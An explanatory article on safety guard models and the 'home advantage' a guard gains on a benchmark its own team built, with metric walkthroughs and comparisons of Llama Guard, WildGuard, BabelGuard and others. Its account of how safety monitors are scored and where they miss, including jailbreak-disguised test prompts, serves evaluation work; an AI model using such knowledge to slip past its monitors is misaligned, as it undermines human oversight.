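# Home advantage when one team builds both the safety benchmark and the guard model

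## What are guard models, and why do their makers also write the tests?

A guard model is a classifier that labels the text going into or coming out of an AI system as safe or unsafe. It works alongside a larger model that chats or carries out tasks. The product's developer decides what happens to flagged text, which is usually blocked. Meta, Alibaba, NVIDIA and others publish guard models for anyone to use. They compare these models on safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts or responses, each labeled safe or unsafe. Often the team that trained a guard also wrote the benchmark, and the guard tends to do better on it than on other teams' benchmarks. How much someone choosing a guard should trust the better result depends on what causes it.

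An input guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the larger model, and an output guard checks the response before it reaches the user. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind Meta's first guard, gives an example in which the two checks disagree. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America. The prompt is odd but harmless, so an input guard should pass it. The chatbot tells the user to steal one from the zoo, which an output guard should flag as criminal planning.

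Some guards also judge whether the chatbot refused. In *WildGuard*, a project of the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) explain why this is needed with the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. A helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, so a developer cannot tell from a harm label alone that the chatbot is too cautious.

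A guard is also "a tax on every request", according to *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison that the testing company Artificial Analysis ran in partnership with NVIDIA. Blocking a bad prompt early avoids running the main model, but checking an answer may mean holding it back until the guard has finished. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes one version of its guard that avoids this wait by judging the answer token by token as it appears, so that the developer can cut it off partway. *AgentDoG* (2026), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, presents a guard for AI agents that reads the whole record of an agent's actions and tool results rather than a single exchange, because an agent can do damage halfway through a job and still finish with a polite, harmless message.

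### What counts as unsafe

Training or scoring a guard requires a definition of unsafe. The taxonomy is the list of harm categories that the guard recognises, such as violence or privacy. The policy is that list plus the rules for separating safe from unsafe in each category.

Two guard models can have the same category but define it differently. Under the 2023 Llama Guard policy, if a user expresses an intent to self-harm, a reply without links to health resources counts as unsafe, however supportive it is. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the model card of a later version, has a category with nearly the same name, but it covers responses that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. On a literal reading, a supportive reply without links would be safe under that definition.

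What counts as unsafe also depends on context. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025) at the gaming platform Roblox point out in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* that talk of dating may be acceptable in a product for adults but inappropriate in one for children. Some teams deliberately leave borderline cases undecided. In *Aegis2.0*, a dataset from NVIDIA, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) let annotators mark an ambiguous item "Needs Caution", and Qwen3Guard has a similar "controversial" label. A developer can then treat those items as safe or unsafe. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) goes further and accepts a policy that the user writes.

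### How the scores work

Most comparisons between guards come down to four counts: unsafe items caught, unsafe items missed, safe items flagged by mistake and safe items let through. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 11B Vision*, the card of a guard for prompts that combine text with an image, gives rates but no counts. For a test of 1,000 items, these counts would produce its published rates:

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
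|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe items | 253 | 153 | 406 |
| Safe items | 31 | 563 | 594 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guard catches, here 253 out of 406, or 0.623. Precision is the share of flagged items that are unsafe, 253 out of 284, or 0.891. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that the guard flags, 31 out of 594, or about 0.052. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.733. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers, so a guard that flags almost nothing cannot get a high F1, and one that flags everything gets a high F1 only if most of the test items are unsafe.

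F1 also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe items in the test. About 41% of the items in the table are unsafe, compared with roughly 7% in ToxicChat, a public benchmark of real user prompts. On a test with ToxicChat's mix, a guard with the same recall and false positive rate would have a precision of about 0.47, because false alarms from the many safe items would slightly outnumber the correct detections. Its F1 would fall to about 0.54. Whoever assembles a benchmark therefore partly determines the score by choosing the mix.

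Many guards produce a score as well as a verdict. Llama Guard's score is the probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first token of its output, and a developer picks the threshold above which to block. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes a guard's performance across all thresholds. A perfect guard has an AUPRC of 1, and random scores give an AUPRC about equal to the share of unsafe items. Some commercial moderation services return only a verdict, so *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing guards against written policies, uses F1, recall and false positive rate instead of AUPRC.

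### Teams that build both

The table below lists teams that have built both a guard and a test for it. Meta keeps its tests in-house, including the one used in the Llama Guard 4 card that NVIDIA hosts. Most of the other teams publish theirs. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) draws safety rules from 17 regulatory sources in 13 language settings. Its list of rival guards and benchmarks includes two more pairs, PolyGuard and NVIDIA's CultureGuard. *BingoGuard* (2025) adds a guard that grades severity and a test of 988 items sorted into four levels of harm.

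| Team | Guard | Test | Year | Public test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama Guard | Held-out quarter of its own labelled data | 2023 | No |
| Meta | Llama Guard 3 | Internal test | 2024 | No |
| Meta | Llama Guard 4 | In-house test | 2025 | No |
| AI2 | WildGuard | WildGuardTest | 2024 | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Llama 3.1 AegisGuard | Aegis 2.0 test split | 2025 | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 (CultureGuard) | Nemotron Safety Guard Dataset v3 | 2025 | Yes |
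| Yin and colleagues | BingoGuard | BingoGuardTest | 2025 | Unconfirmed |
| Kumar and colleagues | PolyGuard | PolyGuardPrompts | 2025 | Yes |
| Alibaba | Qwen3Guard | Qwen3GuardTest | 2025 | Yes |
| Roblox | Roblox Guard 1.0 | RobloxGuard-Eval | 2025 | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | AgentDoG | ATBench | 2026 | Yes |
| Universities of Illinois and Chicago, Fudan University | BabelGuard | BabelSafe | 2026 | Unconfirmed |

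It would be easy to read this list as a list of companies marking their own homework. The ordinary reasons for it are duller.

There is no standard taxonomy of harms to test against. Llama Guard started with six categories, Qwen3Guard has nine, Aegis 2.0 has 12 core categories and nine finer ones, and Roblox has 25. Inan and colleagues considered mapping one team's categories onto another's but decided against it. Some categories have no counterpart (Google's Perspective API, an older moderation tool, has none for self-harm), and two teams with identical lists can still have different rules about what to allow. Meta has since trained Llama Guard 3 on a hazard taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons, hoping others would adopt it, but Alibaba's Qwen3Guard came out later with its own categories.

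Labelled harmful data is also expensive and unpleasant to make. For Aegis 2.0, Ghosh and colleagues used about twelve annotators over six months. They produced 86,736 annotations, at least three per item, and agreed with each other about 74% of the time. The annotators volunteered from a professional workforce and first signed an acknowledgement that they would be reading adult content. Using someone else's data was not simple either, because GPT-4 had generated 85% of WildGuard's training set, which restricts its commercial use.

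A team that has paid for such a collection will naturally hold some of it back as a benchmark. Meta split its 13,997 labelled prompts and responses at random, with three-quarters for training and a quarter for evaluation. NVIDIA set aside 1,984 of 34,248 items. WildGuardTest began as a split of 1,725 prompt-response pairs from AI2's synthetic data, and BabelSafe's 51,000 items are divided into 31,000 for training and 20,000 for testing. In each case the test data came from the same collection as the training data, though nobody set out to design a test that their own guard would pass.

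Makers of guard models sometimes write their own tests because no suitable outside test exists. Meta said its image guard was, to its knowledge, the first of its kind, so it used an internal test. AI2 found existing evaluations weak on jailbreaks (prompts written to slip past safeguards) and on refusals. Alibaba had people label the reasoning traces of models that think before answering. The agent benchmarks that Shanghai AI Laboratory examined left out risks such as a tampered tool description. Roblox needed examples of directing users off the platform and soliciting donations, which general benchmarks hardly cover. But a maker's own test does not always fill such gaps well. Of the 2,872 examples in RobloxGuard-Eval, 67 concern directing users off the platform, five concern soliciting donations and two concern paid random items, so the overall score barely reflects how a guard performs on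 the last two categories.

Builders still have good reason to test a guard model on their own benchmark. They need to know whether the guard follows their policy, and an outside benchmark with a different policy cannot show this. In the comparison by Nandwana and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 3.5% on RobloxGuard-Eval. This score is nearly meaningless as a judgment of Llama Guard 3, since Meta never trained it to enforce Roblox's rules on profanity or political figures. But it is useful to Roblox, because it shows that the company could not use that guard off the shelf. Inan and colleagues used their own test to measure how well Llama Guard had learned its task, and other people's tests to measure how well it adapted.

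Scores on a team's own benchmark become a problem when people use them to rank guard models. Meta acknowledges in the Llama Guard 3 card that each model "is expected to perform better" on a dataset whose policy matches its own. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which pairs an image guard with its own benchmark, lists overfitting to a fixed policy catalog among the risks of release.

### Home advantage

A guard's home benchmark is one that its own team made, and every other benchmark is an away benchmark. Home advantage is how much larger the guard's lead over its rivals is at home than away:

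home advantage = (guard's score − rivals' score, at home) − (guard's score − rivals' score, away)

The home and away leads must be calculated against the same rivals, using the same metric. The comparison uses leads rather than raw scores because benchmarks differ in difficulty. A guard model can score lower on its own team's benchmark than on other benchmarks and still have a home advantage if its rivals' scores drop further.

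BabelSafe makes a convenient example because Zhao and colleagues report both halves. Averaged over the benchmark's plain queries, reworked queries and responses, the larger BabelGuard model has an F1 of 0.84 and PolyGuard's Qwen-based model has 0.46. On six outside benchmarks the averages are 0.82 and 0.77. BabelGuard's lead is thus 0.38 at home and 0.05 away, a home advantage of 0.33. (One of the six is PolyGuard's own home benchmark. Leaving it out raises the figure to about 0.35.)

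The home advantage disappears against gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard that takes a written policy at the time of use. It averages 0.77 on BabelSafe and 0.71 elsewhere, so BabelGuard's lead over it is slightly smaller on BabelSafe. Zhao and colleagues gave BabelGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard the relevant risk category and rule for each BabelSafe item, but gave PolyGuard neither. This fits the idea that much of a home lead comes from knowing the rules, but it is only one comparison, and gpt-oss-safeguard is also nearly three times the size of the other two guards.

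Home advantage is a difference between scores. It does not imply fraud, since it can appear in a paper with honest numbers and open data. It also differs from contamination, in which test items or near copies of them end up in a model's training data. Contamination can benefit any guard whose developers scraped a public test, whoever wrote it. Zhao and colleagues kept every response item out of BabelGuard's training, and its F1 on those items is still double PolyGuard's. Familiarity with a format may be enough to help. *BraveGuard* (2026), a rival project on guards for agents, notes that the records in ATBench follow the structure used in AgentDoG's training data.

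Papers on guards often use a looser word, "in-domain", for a test that resembles the training data. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) uses it for all the results of a guard trained on a combination of Aegis, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat, which came from three separate teams. A benchmark can therefore be in-domain for a guard and still count as away. Roblox Guard's training mix includes data from Aegis, WildGuard and BeaverTails, and its makers also report scores on the matching tests. Any benefit from that training raises its away scores, so the formula will tend to understate how much the guard gains from a familiar test.

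## How does a shared taxonomy raise the builder's score?

A guard model and its home benchmark usually share a policy, so the test labels follow the same rules that the guard learned in training. A guard from another team loses points wherever its policy differs, even if it applies its own rules without error.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 items, 500 are unsafe under the test's policy. Another team's guard applies its own policy perfectly, but that policy omits 100 of the unsafe items and treats 50 of the safe ones as unsafe. It therefore catches 400 unsafe items, misses 100 and raises 50 false alarms, which gives it a precision of 0.89, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.84. The benchmark builder's guard uses the test's policy but errs at random on 8% of items. It catches 460 unsafe items, misses 40 and raises 40 false alarms, so its F1 is higher, at 0.92, even though it applies its policy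 less accurately.

The home guard could have been much less accurate and still won. When half the items are unsafe, a guard with random errors has an F1 of one minus its error rate, so the home guard keeps its lead until it gets nearly 16% of items wrong. The visitor cannot catch up by improving, because it already applies its own policy without error. If the visitor's team relabels the same 1,000 items under that policy, the visitor scores 1.00 and the home guard falls to about 0.78. That gives the home guard an advantage of 0.29 at home, without shared data or leaked test items.

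The two policies in this example disagree on 15% of items, close to the rate reported for a real guard. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a 14-category guard from the AI company Reflection. The team had two large language models check ten public benchmark sets against Iris's policy. The two models agreed that the original label conflicted with the policy for 16.0% of prompts and 16.2% of responses, and the team removed those items before its main comparison. That comparison also included the two models as competitors. Removing items where both disagreed with the label tends to raise their scores, so the filtered results are not neutral either.

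A guard's makers can mistake a difference in policy for an error in the benchmark. *CourtGuard* (2026), a framework for applying new policies without retraining, lists items that it says other datasets wrongly labelled safe. One is a claim that cinnamon and raw eggs can help regulate blood sugar. CourtGuard counts it as unsafe under a rule against presenting false information as fact, but the original label is wrong only if the dataset's makers had such a rule. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on another guard, reports that the guard's own developers re-judged 1,420 of its failures and attributed 77% of the apparent misses to benchmark errors, compared with 3% of the false alarms. The disputed misses included jokes about demographic groups and obvious hyperbole. Some of those labels may well be careless, but a guard with a narrower policy than the benchmark's would produce the same imbalance.

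### Llama Guard at home and away

An in-policy test is labelled under the policy the guard was trained on, and an off-policy test is labelled under a different policy. Meta's 2023 paper on the first Llama Guard reported results on the two separately. The model is long out of date, but few later papers show the effect of a policy so clearly.

Inan and colleagues took the opening user messages from a public Anthropic dataset on harmlessness and used an internal Llama model to generate replies, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team, which normally attacks models to find their weaknesses, labelled the prompts and responses under Meta's policy. Meta then set aside a random quarter of the labelled data as the test set, so the same people had applied the same rules to the training and test data.

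The scores below are AUPRC, with Google's Perspective API as a second rival.

| Test | Llama Guard | OpenAI API | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test, prompts | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| Meta's test, responses | 0.953 | 0.769 | 0.699 |
| OpenAI's moderation dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

On prompts, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.181 higher than that of OpenAI's API on Meta's test and 0.009 lower on OpenAI's, a home advantage of 0.19. That figure also includes whatever OpenAI's API gained from being scored on OpenAI's own test. Llama Guard led by 0.038 on ToxicChat, which neither company built. Compared with that lead, its home advantage on Meta's test is 0.14. Both estimates are approximate because the tests have different shares of unsafe items, which affects AUPRC.

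The category scores in the next table show where much of the lead came from. The last column is approximately the result random scores would produce under the rule that Inan and colleagues used for the API, calculated from the number of prompts in each category and the 7,228 safe prompts.

| Category | Prompts, training and test | Llama Guard | OpenAI API | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and hate | 1,750 | 0.857 | 0.666 | 0.19 |
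| Criminal planning | 3,915 | 0.927 | 0.596 | 0.35 |
| Self-harm | 89 | 0.842 | 0.417 | 0.01 |
| Sexual content | 283 | 0.692 | 0.231 | 0.04 |
| Regulated substances | 566 | 0.944 | 0.085 | 0.07 |
| Guns and illegal weapons | 166 | 0.798 | 0.035 | 0.02 |

OpenAI's API had eleven categories at the time, all for types of hate, harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence. It had no category for guns or drugs, and it did barely better than guessing on both. A score of 0.035 is therefore almost no evidence of how well OpenAI had built its classifier. Like the visiting guard in the invented example, the API needed an added category to raise its score.

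Missing categories do not explain the whole gap. OpenAI's API had a category for sexual content and still scored 0.231 on it, compared with Llama Guard's 0.692. The two companies may have defined the category differently, or the API may have been worse at detecting sexual content. The samples are also small, since a quarter of the data would hold about 70 prompts on sexual content and about 22 on self-harm.

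Inan and colleagues scored the categories by a rule that was easier on the rival APIs than on Llama Guard. They tested Llama Guard on each category against everything else in the test, so flagging a plan for an unarmed burglary as a gun violation counted as an error. For the APIs, they dropped unsafe items from other categories and used only safe items as negatives, because the APIs' fixed outputs did not map neatly onto Meta's categories. They warn that this rule for the APIs "can produce optimistic results", so the gap on guns is, if anything, understated. In the overall scores, an API also got credit for flagging an unsafe item under any of its own categories, even an irrelevant one.

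*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) describes the Llama Guard family as trained and evaluated within one policy. That is true of Meta's own test, but Meta's paper also reports two tests on benchmarks built by others. The 2026 paper still proposes a good evaluation, in which each guard is trained under one of five safety policies and tested under the others.

### Giving the guard the test's policy

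If a guard loses points because it has the wrong policy, the obvious remedy is to give it the right one. Llama Guard's prompt includes a list of categories with descriptions, and a developer can swap in a different list without retraining the model. To train the model to use the list, Inan and colleagues deleted categories that were not violated from some training examples. In other examples, they deleted the violated categories and changed the correct answer to "safe".

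They then tried the remedy on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with Meta's own categories in the prompt and 0.847 with OpenAI's. Adding two to four examples per category to OpenAI's categories raised the score to 0.872, above the 0.856 scored by OpenAI's own API. Most of the gain came from the examples, which makes sense because a category name and a short description leave many borderline cases open, and a few well-chosen examples settle some of them.

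Supplying the category list also changes what the away scores mean. In the first table, Llama Guard's results on OpenAI's dataset and ToxicChat already include the benefit of the right list, which the fixed APIs could not use. Supplying the policy to one guard and not another can itself create an advantage. *CourtGuard* calls one model's result on its human-checked data "expected" because the model's prompt was written to match the annotators' taxonomy.

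Several guards from 2025 and 2026 use this idea and accept whatever policy the developer writes. The approach clearly helps on tests from outside the guard's own team. *Safety Through Reasoning*, an NVIDIA study (Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien, 2025), used two sets of custom policies written by other researchers, one that forbids things like tax advice and one that allows content most taxonomies prohibit, such as slurs in a game. WildGuard, whose prompt has no place for a policy, averaged an F1 of 0.832 on ordinary safety benchmarks but only 0.688 on the custom policies. A newer model that NVIDIA trained on WildGuard's data averaged 0.845 on the custom policies, and a version that reasons in writing before it answers averaged 0.878. Both were within 0.01 of WildGuard on the ordinary benchmarks. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from reading the policy, and a smaller part from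 reasoning about it, although NVIDIA's models also started from a different base model.

### How well do guards follow unfamiliar policies?

Many of the best-known results for policy-following guards come from tests that the guards' own makers wrote. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Maryland and Capital One, introduced a guard together with a benchmark, DynaBench. The benchmark's rules cover business policies, such as "Do not give discounts", as much as safety. The team wrote the 543 test examples separately from the training set and made sure that no rule appeared in both.

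DynaGuard-8B has an F1 of 73.1% on DynaBench, while Llama Guard 3 has 13.1%, even though it also received the policy, as a custom category. On six safety benchmarks from other teams, DynaGuard averages 81.1% and Llama Guard 3 averages 72.1%. DynaGuard's lead is therefore 60 points on DynaBench and 9 points on the other benchmarks, which gives it a home advantage of 51 points. Its home advantage is slightly negative against GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model that can also read a policy, because DynaGuard leads by 3.0 points on DynaBench and 4.2 on the other benchmarks. BabelGuard's home advantage similarly disappeared against gpt-oss-safeguard.

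DynaGuard could not have memorised the test rules, which were new to it, but it had been trained on the same kind of task. When Hoover and colleagues trained a small general model, Qwen3-4B, on ordinary safety data, it scored 33.3% on DynaBench. The same model scored 75.4% when trained on DynaBench's training set. Some of that gain is an ability to follow policies, and some may be familiarity with how one team writes them.

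Comparing two policy-following guards on each other's benchmarks helps separate the effect of a shared taxonomy from other sources of home advantage. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *UNIGUARD* while evaluating their own guard. PolicyGuard-4B has an F1 of 87.6% on its home benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, where DynaGuard-4B scores 59.3%, about the same as Llama Guard 3. On DynaBench, its own home benchmark, DynaGuard-4B leads by 75.5% to 72.0%. Relative to the other, each guard does about 32 points better at home than away, although both read the policy they are given. The benchmarks differ in content as well as policies, since PolicyGuardBench consists of records of AI agents using the web and DynaBench consists of conversations with chatbots.

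The size of that advantage is uncertain. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) reports a score of 77.0% for DynaGuard-4B on PolicyGuardBench, nearly 18 points higher than Pham and colleagues report. With that score, the home advantage would be about 14 points. Two outside teams ran the same guard on the same benchmark and got very different results, so single published scores for these guards deserve some caution.

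*AdaGuard* (2026) follows the same pattern. On its own test, AdaptiveSafety, the guard has a higher F1 than GPT-5.2 and beats the commercial guard Jev by 5.3 F1 points. But on DynaBench, Jev beats it on accuracy and GPT-5.2 beats it on F1.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also seems to do slightly better on the company's own tests. OpenAI's internal test gives a guard several policies at once and counts an item as correct only if the guard is right about all of them. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the 120b model got 46.3% of items right, compared with 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5-thinking. The 120b model also led GPT-5-thinking by 3.1 points in F1 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation dataset, but trailed it by 1.7 points on ToxicChat, the only one of the three tests that OpenAI did not make. These are small differences between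 two models from one company, but they are consistent with a home advantage.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, from researchers at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne who built none of the guards they tested. They criticise DynaBench because rules such as "Never use emojis" are closer to general instructions than to safety policy. Their benchmark pairs 1,000 conversations with policies at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, each rule stands alone. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so that one rule can cancel another. The third rewrites the policy using an invented framework and concepts, so that a model cannot rely on what it learned about safety in training. A model gets credit only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, which number between five and seven on average.

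| Model and method | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

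Exact match is a harsh standard, and a developer who only needs to know whether to block a message would see better results than these, so the differences between rows are more informative. Given a whole policy that contained exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never found the right set of rules. When Zhang and colleagues gave it one rule at a time, with the relevant context already picked out, it came fairly close to GPT-5.5. So it can apply a rule it has never seen, but it does poorly when it has to work out how thirty rules interact. Checking each rule separately also takes dozens of calls per conversation, which is a lot for a filter that is supposed to use little compute.

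DynaGuard's near-zero scores raise the question of whether it uses the policy in its prompt. Li and colleagues tested this by deleting only the rule that an unsafe conversation violated, so that the right answer became "safe". DynaGuard-8B changed its verdict in 36% of cases. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model with no guard training, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it could reason first. Just reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% on a different policy test. Li and colleagues were promoting a rival guard, but others can easily repeat the deletion test. It checks for the behaviour that Meta tried to train into Llama Guard in 2023.

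A guard that still flags a conversation after the rule is removed from its prompt is relying on what it learned in training, so putting a policy in the prompt will not make the comparison fair when it is tested on someone else's benchmark. Some newer benchmarks measure this reliance directly. *PolicyShiftGuard* tests a guard on the same image under two policies that require opposite answers, and it reports results for policy definitions held out of training separately from results for those seen in training.

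Giving rival models the builder's policy may not close the gap. On Reflection's own benchmark, Ovalle and colleagues gave Iris's policy to every model that could accept one. The specialised guards, including gpt-oss-safeguard, still trailed Iris by more than 10 F1 points on both prompts and responses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general model, came within 0.3 points of Iris on prompts, so a strong enough model can get most of what it needs from the policy text, at least for prompts. On responses, the best rival was nearly 8 points behind.

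Iris was trained on 60,361 examples labelled under Reflection's policy, while the other guards had only the written policy. A written policy leaves many borderline cases undecided, and the builder's guard has trained on thousands of them with labels. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard when it reasons from a policy alone. Iris may also just be a better classifier than the other guards.

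## How does shared data raise the builder's score?

A guard model and a benchmark built by the same team usually share a data pipeline, the process that produces examples and labels. Every pipeline leaves patterns in its output that have little to do with harm, such as recurring phrases, overrepresented topics or one model's way of labelling borderline cases. A guard that learns these patterns in training scores higher on tests that also contain them, which are mostly its own team's.

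### What a guard can learn at each step

WildGuardMix, the dataset behind AI2's WildGuard, is a good example because Rao and colleagues describe its pipeline in unusual detail. It consists of 86,759 training items and a much smaller test set, WildGuardTest.

To create the seed prompts that start the pipeline, the team listed narrow topics by hand, such as body shaming, under 13 kinds of harm, and GPT-4 wrote harmful requests about each one. GPT-4 also wrote harmless requests that sound alarming, such as how to strike a match safely. A guard trained on these prompts learns which topics the team thought of. It may also learn to tell harmful from harmless requests by their tone or length, since GPT-4 worked from different instructions for each kind. The team filtered out harmful requests that shared too many three-word sequences, but this filter removes copies, not requests that merely share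 a style.

The team then collected jailbreak tactics from logs of real chats and rewrote each seed prompt using two to seven of them, chosen at random. It disguised harmless prompts as well as harmful ones, so the disguise does not reveal the label. But WildGuard trained on more than 20,000 prompts that used tactics from this pool, and the jailbreaks in WildGuardTest draw on the same pool.

Eight language models then wrote the responses, each prompted with an extra sentence telling it either to comply or to refuse. The sentence for refusals called the request "nuanced and potentially harmful", and the models' refusals may well echo that wording. A guard can learn to spot these stock refusals without getting better at spotting a chatbot's refusals in normal use.

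Length can also be a clue to whether a response is safe. For BabelSafe, Zhao and colleagues told the model writing safe responses to stay under 200 words, but set no limit for unsafe ones. BabelGuard never trained on the responses, so it could not learn this difference. The team also added 1,000 safe responses that match unsafe ones in length and tone.

GPT-4 labelled much of WildGuard's training data. When human annotators checked 500 items, their majority agreed with GPT-4 on 92% of prompt labels and 95% of refusal labels, but only 82% of harmful-response labels. WildGuard therefore learned GPT-4's answer where GPT-4 and people differ.

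Three people judged each item in WildGuardTest, and the majority decided its label. The team then ran GPT-4 on the test and rechecked every item where it disagreed with the annotators. This check is sensible, but because it covered only disagreements, it could not catch mistakes that the annotators and GPT-4 both made, and it could only move labels towards GPT-4's view.

### Same items, same source or same labeller

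BabelSafe passes checks for leaked test data, which look for items shared between the training and test sets. Zhao and colleagues found no text that appears in both sets. They also used a text-similarity model to match each test query with the closest training query for the same rule. They read the 14 pairs that scored 0.70 or higher and found no near copies.

The team generated the two halves of BabelSafe in separate runs, but from the same rules and templates. Two queries can describe different scenarios but have the same structure and tone, and a duplicate check won't flag them.

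A shared labeller is harder still to detect, because the training and test texts need not resemble each other. GPT-4 labelled 9,491 prompts from older Anthropic datasets that are in WildGuard's training set. A guard that has learned GPT-4's judgement from those labels could score higher on any test that GPT-4 helped to label, whatever its topic.

### WildGuard at home and away

Rao and colleagues compared WildGuard with other models on WildGuardTest and ten public tests. Five of the ten cover prompts, four cover responses and one covers refusals. The table gives F1, averaged over the public tests in each group.

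| Model | Prompts, WildGuardTest | Prompts, public tests | Responses, WildGuardTest | Responses, public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 86.1 | 75.4 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4 | 87.9 | 84.6 | 77.3 | 82.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.9 | 77.0 | 66.5 | 73.0 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 76.8 | 80.9 |

WildGuard has a home advantage of about 9 points over Llama Guard 2 on prompts. It has none on responses, where MD-Judge, a guard that classifies only responses, outscores it on WildGuardTest. On refusals, WildGuard leads a specialised detector by 18.5 points on both WildGuardTest and the public test. The public test is hardly independent of WildGuardTest, though, because AI2 generated its responses with the same models and collected its labels in a similar way.

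WildGuard also has no home advantage over GPT-4. GPT-4 is a far bigger general model, which may be enough to explain this. But GPT-4 also generated many of the prompts and labelled much of the training data, so WildGuardTest is partly GPT-4's home benchmark too.

Most of WildGuard's lead over Llama Guard 2 comes from jailbreaks. It is ahead by 39 points on disguised prompts and by 6 on plain ones. Some of that lead reflects a real difference in ability, since Llama Guard 2 was poor at jailbreaks. Rao and colleagues retrained WildGuard four times, leaving out one source of training data each time, to see what each source contributed. The table shows how each omission changed F1 on prompts.

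| Source left out | WildGuardTest | Public tests |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic jailbreaks | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Synthetic plain prompts | +0.9 | −2.5 |
| Real user prompts | −0.2 | −2.2 |
| Prompts by paid annotators | −2.1 | −1.3 |

The synthetic jailbreaks were worth three times as much at home as away. The synthetic plain prompts, which also have siblings in WildGuardTest, did not help there at all, so a shared source does not always raise the score. (These are single training runs, and a difference of one point may be noise.)

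The clearest case of a shared source involves ToxicChat, a benchmark that WildGuard's builders did not make. ToxicChat's prompts come from a chatbot demo run by the research group LMSYS. WildGuard's training set included 1,888 real user prompts, only about 2% of the total, and some of them came from LMSYS chat logs. Leaving out those 1,888 prompts lowered WildGuard's ToxicChat score by 10.3 points, which accounts for nearly all of the drop on public tests. WildGuard also trained on 3,099 prompts from the training half of NVIDIA's first Aegis dataset, and it scored 89.4 on the Aegis test, compared with 84.8 for the better of NVIDIA's two guards.

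These results date from 2024, but WildGuardTest is still in use. Artificial Analysis uses 1,699 of the test's items as one of three datasets in its guard comparison. The PolyGuard team's benchmark, PolyGuardPrompts, is a version of WildGuardTest in 17 languages. Zhao and colleagues ran newer guards on it. The largest Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.85 on prompts and 0.71 on responses, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had 0.86 and 0.75, and Llama Guard 4 had 0.66 and 0.49. None of the three scored higher than WildGuard did on the English original, although translation makes the comparison only approximate.

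### Does BabelGuard overfit to BabelSafe?

Zhao and colleagues trained the main version of BabelGuard on data from BabelSafe, a more recent pipeline, plus 50,000 items from two other training sets, PolyGuard's and NVIDIA's. The six outside benchmarks include companion tests for both of those sets, so they trained another version on BabelSafe alone to address overfitting. The table shows F1 for the 7B models.

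| Outside test | BabelSafe only | With added data | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts, queries | about 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| PolyGuardPrompts, responses | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| XSafety | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| RTP-LX | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| MultiJail | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| CSRT | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| NVIDIA's test, queries | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| NVIDIA's test, responses | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
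| Average | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The added data raised the scores on NVIDIA's test by 0.05 and 0.12 and barely changed the scores on the other benchmarks. So most of the main version's gain on "outside" benchmarks came from NVIDIA's test, whose training set it had been trained on. PolyGuard's data did not have the same effect on PolyGuardPrompts.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that BabelGuard "does not overfit to BabelSafe". They are right if overfitting means doing badly on other tests, because a version trained only on BabelSafe outscores PolyGuard, the best rival guard, by 0.02 on other people's tests. But that doesn't show that the BabelSafe score fairly measures the gap between the two guards. On BabelSafe, the same version averages 0.82 and PolyGuard 0.46, a lead of 0.36.

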